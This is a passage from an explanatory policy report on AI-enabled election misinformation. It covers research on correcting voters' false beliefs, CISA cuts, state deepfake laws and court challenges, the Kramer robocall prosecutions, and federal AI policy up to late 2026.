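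The third experiment, with about 2,000 of the original American participants, tested the facts with and without the warning. Belief in false statements about elections was 19.5 per cent among people who received neither, 12.3 per cent among those who received both, and 10.6 per cent among those who received the facts alone. The facts alone also improved five of six measures of election confidence and beliefs about fraud. With the warning added, none of the six improved significantly, although the difference between the two versions was statistically significant on only one measure. Carey and colleagues attributed the improvements to new factual information.

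That favours the council's request that election offices publish the rules over its request to civic groups and news media, which was partly to warn voters that someone might target them with lies. The Brennan Center's checklist included a similar warning.

Speed matters too, and AI can help with it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, gave 4,293 registered voters an AI-written article that either rebutted an election myth or discussed office work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the myth. Average belief in the myth, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among those who had read about office work and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the rebuttal. Rebuttals worked as well without human review as with it. A week later, the effect on belief was smaller but still detectable, while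 a small gain in confidence in the national count had disappeared. An office that explains its safeguards in September should therefore expect to explain them again in late October.

Outside researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* doubted that one message could do much for voters who hear false claims every day. The studies also measured beliefs about fraud and didn't test Lawson's main worry, whether a voter who receives a false text about a polling place still goes to the right one. Correcting a polling place should be easier than correcting a political belief because the voter has no stake in the wrong answer, but the correction has to arrive before the polls close.

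### Too few .gov sites

Most election offices didn't have a .gov address in 2024, so a voter who trusted only .gov addresses would have rejected most genuine election websites. An earlier study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, reported by MeriTalk, found .gov addresses on 1,747 of 7,010 election websites, or 25 per cent. Jackson and colleagues cited a 2024 figure of 31 per cent.

The address is free, but switching to it has costs. Some offices share a website with the rest of the county, lack technical staff, or have the old address painted on their vehicles. Verifying social media accounts could also be tedious. One official had to submit an ID to Facebook five times.

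A 2024 Minnesota law required cities and counties that administer absentee voting to adopt a .gov address by 1 June 2026, or to apply by then and finish the move by June 2028. But on 17 February 2026 CISA stopped processing new .gov requests because of a lapse in federal funding. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Deadline Approaching* warned members that the deadline still stood, even though those who hadn't applied might be unable to.

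### After the federal cuts

The pause was part of a much larger withdrawal. The federal government has cut thousands of workers responsible for election security since Trump's second term began, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. By April 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had gone about two months without funding, and CISA, one of its agencies, needed a special exception to spend on anything but salaries, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026).

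ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026) reported that CISA released a security plan for the midterms only 40 days before the vote, which election officials called too late. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day, but *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that staffing cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. In 2024 CISA had run a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, but the day before the 2026 midterms the New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent (quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) found that some officials also feared Trump had compromised the agency. These officials may hesitate to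 share information with CISA even when it offers help.

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 75 per cent of local officials said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts. Of the 8,760 people invited, 834 responded, so they may not be typical, although the Brennan Center weighted the results by region and size of jurisdiction.

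The cuts damaged some of the advice much more than the rest. The Brennan Center's 2024 checklist relied on CISA for vulnerability scans, security assessments and phishing training. Carey and colleagues took their explanations of American election security from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which Scientific American reported is gone. Aspen Digital's recommendations to election offices depended on the federal government mainly for .gov addresses. A county can still keep a contact list, call people back and get to know local clergy without federal help.

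Advice that relied on platforms was fragile from the start. The programme for the February 2024 conference listed representatives from Google, Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube for a closed discussion with state communications staff. But that same month, Latkowski noted that X had drastically cut the team that limited election disinformation, and cooperation between states and technology companies had weakened further by the 2026 midterms. A county should still report a false post to the platform, but its rapid-response plan has to work even if nobody there replies.

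### Newer training

Some of the more recent help comes from universities such as Arizona State, which runs an AI and elections clinic with The Elections Group. The clinic follows recommendations from an advisory committee to Arizona's secretary of state. According to a presentation published by NASS (2025), the committee included Aspen Digital's Tom Latkowski and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, so the clinic isn't wholly independent of the people behind the earlier advice.

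The clinic teaches officials to use AI as well as to recognise its misuse. Aspen Digital's checklists had mentioned only one use of AI by election offices, translation. Officials seem to want the broader training. In the Brennan Center's survey, 16 per cent of local officials said they used AI at work, up from 5 per cent in 2024, and 46 per cent wanted government guidance on it.

The ASU AI & Elections Clinic's *Learning Curve* reported that officials' average confidence in their understanding of AI rose from 4.81 to 6.98 out of 10 after an hour-long presentation. People often feel more confident right after a lesson, and the clinic's survey didn't test what officials could do. Praetz, whose firm is the clinic's partner, has already used a better test in his exercises, playing officials a fake voicemail and seeing whether anyone calls back.

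## What did he think state and federal law could do?

Lawson thought laws on AI in elections were worth passing but would not be enough. In his March 2024 interview with WRAL, he said it would help to establish what the law allowed, but that states also had to prepare for "bad actors" who "don't care that it's illegal". A month earlier, in the report carried by WYSU, he had told NPR that the new laws and company rules were a good start but would not stop determined offenders, so voters, campaigns and platforms also had to develop social norms about AI.

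### His worry about North Carolina

North Carolina had passed no law on AI in elections before the 2024 general election, which worried Lawson, who lived in Raleigh. He said he had helped other states write theirs. WRAL did not name those states, and neither interview records whether he preferred labels or bans. Only California, Minnesota, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin had laws on AI in elections at the time.

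Tim Moore, the speaker of the state House, saw no need for a new law. He found the technology deeply concerning but thought that faking someone's words was probably already slander or libel. He did not rule out acting later.

A 2022 case supports Moore's point about candidates. Michael Lee, a Republican state senator, sued over an opponent's attack ad. The opponent had to admit that the ad was "not based in actual fact" and later settled, according to *Slopping Towards Bethlehem*, a newsletter from WHQR, a public radio station in Wilmington.

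But defamation law protects reputations, and a false message about a polling place may not mention anyone. A voter who stays home because of it would have no defamation claim. A lawsuit can also outlast the campaign, so a candidate for mayor might not get a remedy until after the election. WRAL noted that North Carolina already made it a crime to spread false information about elections. That law is more relevant to Lawson's main concern than the one Moore cited.

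### Labels and bans

States have mostly passed two kinds of law. Disclosure laws require a label on political media made or altered with AI. Prohibition laws ban certain political deepfakes, often only for a set period before an election.

In August 2026, 29 states had laws on political deepfakes in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the other 26 states require disclosure. Courts had permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii. Ballotpedia's tracker counted 33 states that had enacted laws on political deepfakes, though some of those laws were no longer in effect, according to Ryan (2026) in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*.

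State laws on election deepfakes vary a lot. Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, compared the 18 in place by January 2025. New Hampshire required anyone distributing a fake recording to include a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in between if the recording was long. Minnesota banned deepfakes made without the person's consent and intended to injure a candidate or influence an election, even if they were labeled. Repeat offenders could go to prison for up to five years.

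Fourteen of the 18 laws let a court order someone to stop distributing a fake. Such an order could help a local candidate if the judge acts quickly, but the candidate first has to find a lawyer and identify whoever posted the fake.

Larkin found no apparent prosecutions during the 2024 elections and called the laws largely symbolic. But prosecutions are an incomplete measure of the laws' effect, because they don't include campaigns that label or drop an ad to comply.

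The laws' narrow scope is a bigger weakness. Most define a deepfake as a realistic imitation of a person saying or doing something they did not. The Texas definition that Larkin quoted covered only video, so it would not have applied to the fake Biden robocall. Most deepfake laws would also not apply to messages like the false texts in Fulton County, the kind that worried Lawson most, because those texts imitated nobody's face or voice.

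### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false political speech. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau trace much of this protection to *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. They conclude that most provisions in state deepfake laws face significant obstacles in court. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center similarly told NPR in 2024 that the government generally can't ban lies simply because they are lies, so it has to tailor a law to a particular problem.

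California's law on deceptive election media, AB 2839, failed this test. In 2024 a man who called himself "Mr. Reagan" posted an unlabeled parody video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as the "ultimate diversity hire", and he sued to block the new law. A federal judge suspended it that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in 2025. The state has appealed, Ryan reported.

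The size of the required label helps explain the judge's objection. According to Larkin, California wanted the disclaimer to be at least as large as the largest other text in a video. At that size, the disclaimer could take up most of a short joke.

WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* explains that a second California law, AB 2655, failed instead because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post. Hawaii's law failed on free-speech grounds, Axios reported. It had restricted unlabelled fakes from February to the general election in every even-numbered year.

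Some critics oppose labels as well as bans. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told WHQR that a compulsory label forces people to speak. He also argued that many bills would apply to ordinary people who share memes, and that a court could temporarily block a post during the few weeks when it matters most. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Elections*, for the R Street Institute, McIsaac (2024) doubted that restrictions would reduce the threat much and wanted policymakers to help local election officials prepare instead. Lawson also wanted officials to prepare, but he saw more use for legal rules.

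These objections are much weaker against a law that bans only lies about how to vote. Anyone can check whether a polling place is open, and such a law wouldn't restrict jokes about candidates. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The law wouldn't need to mention AI, and it would apply to a false text whether a person or a machine had written it.

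It would not help a mayoral candidate whose voice is cloned to say something vile. For that problem, a law requiring labels only on ads from political committees is easier to defend than a ban that applies to everyone. California's AB 2355 is such a law, and the rulings that WashU Law describes concern the state's other two laws.

California and Hawaii have since tried broader rules that aren't specific to elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 3 August 2026 and requires disclosure of AI-generated images. Hawaii passed a ban on using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

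### North Carolina since 2024

Lawson's home state still had no law on election deepfakes in September 2026, WHQR reported. Senate Bill 88, which would have required labels on campaign ads with AI-generated content, had died in the House. A newer bill from a bipartisan group of House members would make it a misdemeanour to create a deceptive deepfake to harm a candidate or influence an election. It had been in committee since May.

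Lee had co-sponsored Senate Bill 88. In 2026 his campaign ran a deepfake ad that showed his Democratic opponent, the yoga teacher Jessica Bichler, twisted into an impossible pose. The ad included a joking disclosure that it used AI. Lee told WHQR that the law should regulate deception, not the tool, and that nobody could mistake his ad for a real event. Bichler called the ad creepy and said people should not be able to take someone's likeness "to build a fantasy about her".

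WHQR thought the House bill would probably cover Lee's ad. If so, the bill is open to the same complaint as California's law, because few viewers would have believed that Bichler could wrap her leg around her arm. A disclosure law would have changed little, since Lee had already added a label. Bichler objected to the use of her body and voice, which a label doesn't address.

### What happened to Steve Kramer

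The New Hampshire robocall is the best available test of Lawson's view. Steve Kramer, who commissioned it, faced a federal fine, a criminal trial and a civil suit.

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" applied to AI-generated voices, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explained. Such calls remained legal but subject to a range of restrictions, the law firm Wiley wrote in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), correcting the many headlines that said the FCC had made them illegal. The main restriction is that the caller usually needs the recipient's consent.

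The restrictions apply even if a live person on the line controls the artificial voice. The ruling therefore offers some protection against the real-time synthetic phone conversations Lawson had forecast, if investigators can find the caller. The FCC also said in a statement that the ruling gave states the right to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

In September 2024 the FCC ordered Kramer to pay $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, an offence that did not depend on this ruling or on the use of AI. The agency did not accuse him of breaking the robocall restrictions, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

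Kramer said he would not pay, and he may never have to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fine gathers no interest in the meantime and that ignoring it carries no penalty. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so it has until September 2029 in Kramer's case. There appear to be no reports of a suit so far.

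In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each with a maximum sentence of seven years, and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. His lawyers added that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

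Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear which argument worked. Both arguments depended on the odd circumstances of that primary and had little to do with AI. New Hampshire has since passed a deepfake law, but Larkin describes it as applying within 90 days of a candidate appearing on the ballot. Biden was not on the ballot in January 2024, so a defendant in the same position might try a similar argument.

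The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call brought a civil suit against Kramer under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two New Hampshire election laws. He never responded. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on all four claims and explained that his acquittal did not protect him because the claims relied on different laws and required a lower standard of proof.

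The court calculated damages of $2,500 for each voter, with $500 under the robocall law and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. It then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The voters did not have to show that the call had kept them from voting, as all three had recognised it as a fake and voted anyway.

The judgment also prohibits Kramer from running a similar robocall scheme in any US election, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. It is a limited precedent, although the League called it a critical one. Kramer did not defend himself, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree.

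Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 either, according to an Associated Press story carried by Insurance Journal (2025). He called the suit a publicity stunt.

The phone companies were more cooperative than Kramer. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had faced a proposed fine of $2 million but settled for $1 million and agreed to change its practices, according to NHPR's *Telecom company that sent Biden ‘deepfake’ calls to NH voters* (2024). The League of Women Voters said two other companies, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation, settled the civil suit by agreeing to a plan to prevent similar calls. A telephone company has much more to lose by refusing than Kramer did, because it expects to stay in business and needs its regulator's goodwill.

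This supports Lawson's view but also suggests a refinement, since law did little to make the offender pay and more to change the companies he relied on. North Carolina has taken nearly the opposite approach. From 1 December 2026, people who successfully sue over an illegal robocall can receive $10,000 per call (Van Zandt, 2026, *North Carolina Residents Could Collect $10,000 Per Illegal Robocall Under New Law*). The state's law doesn't impose equivalent liability on the telecom companies that carry the calls, and many illegal callers are abroad, where a North Carolina judgment is hard to collect.

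### Is lying about voting rules a felony?

The checklist on hyperlocal voter suppression from Aspen Digital's advisory council calls it a felony to misrepresent voting rules. This is too broad, as Douglass Mackey's case shows.

Before the 2016 election, Mackey posted false images on social media telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A federal jury convicted him of conspiracy against rights in March 2023, Newsday reported, and he received a seven-month prison sentence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the conviction in July 2025 in *United States v. Mackey*. Prosecutors had not proved that he conspired with anyone, which the crime requires, according to *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction for Twitter Disinformation Scheme*, a summary on a website for federal defence lawyers.

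The reversal was based on a lack of evidence of a conspiracy, so it does not make such lies legal. But it shows that this felony charge doesn't cover a person who acts alone. AI may make that gap more important, because one person can now use it to produce the images, translations and voices that once required helpers.

Other laws may still apply. New Hampshire treats voter suppression as a felony, and the Voting Rights Act allows civil action against people who try to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters. An election office can safely tell the public that a false message about voting may be a crime and that it has reported the message to investigators. Whether sending the message is a felony depends on the state, the wording and how many people were involved.

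### Congress and the White House

Lawson said little in public about what Congress should do. When the Initiative launched, Aspen Digital correctly predicted that comprehensive federal regulation was unlikely before the election, which is the closest thing to a position. In the same announcement, it said that stop-gap rules varied between states. OpenAI later endorsed two federal bills, but that is not evidence of what Lawson thought in 2024.

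Congress has considered such bills for years. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved one bill that would have banned deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates and another that would have required labels on AI-made political ads. Neither became law, and in August 2026 Axios reported that the country still had no federal baseline. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Female politicians have also been targets of such images, but the Act doesn't regulate election deepfakes in general.

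The FCC was developing further rules on AI when Donald Trump won the 2024 election. According to Ramer, the agency has since shown signs of moving towards looser regulation.

Republicans in Washington have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their main tax bill that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. Read literally, it would have threatened many of the election deepfake laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Late that year, as Trump considered putting pressure on the states, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose any federal override of state AI laws. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Even so, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, and the two states that had lost theirs did so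 over free speech.

House Democrats told Axios before the midterms that they would push for a law on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power. Democrats won both houses in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. A federal ban would face the same First Amendment challenge that defeated California's ban, so a bill limited to lies about when, where and how to vote would be more likely to survive in court.
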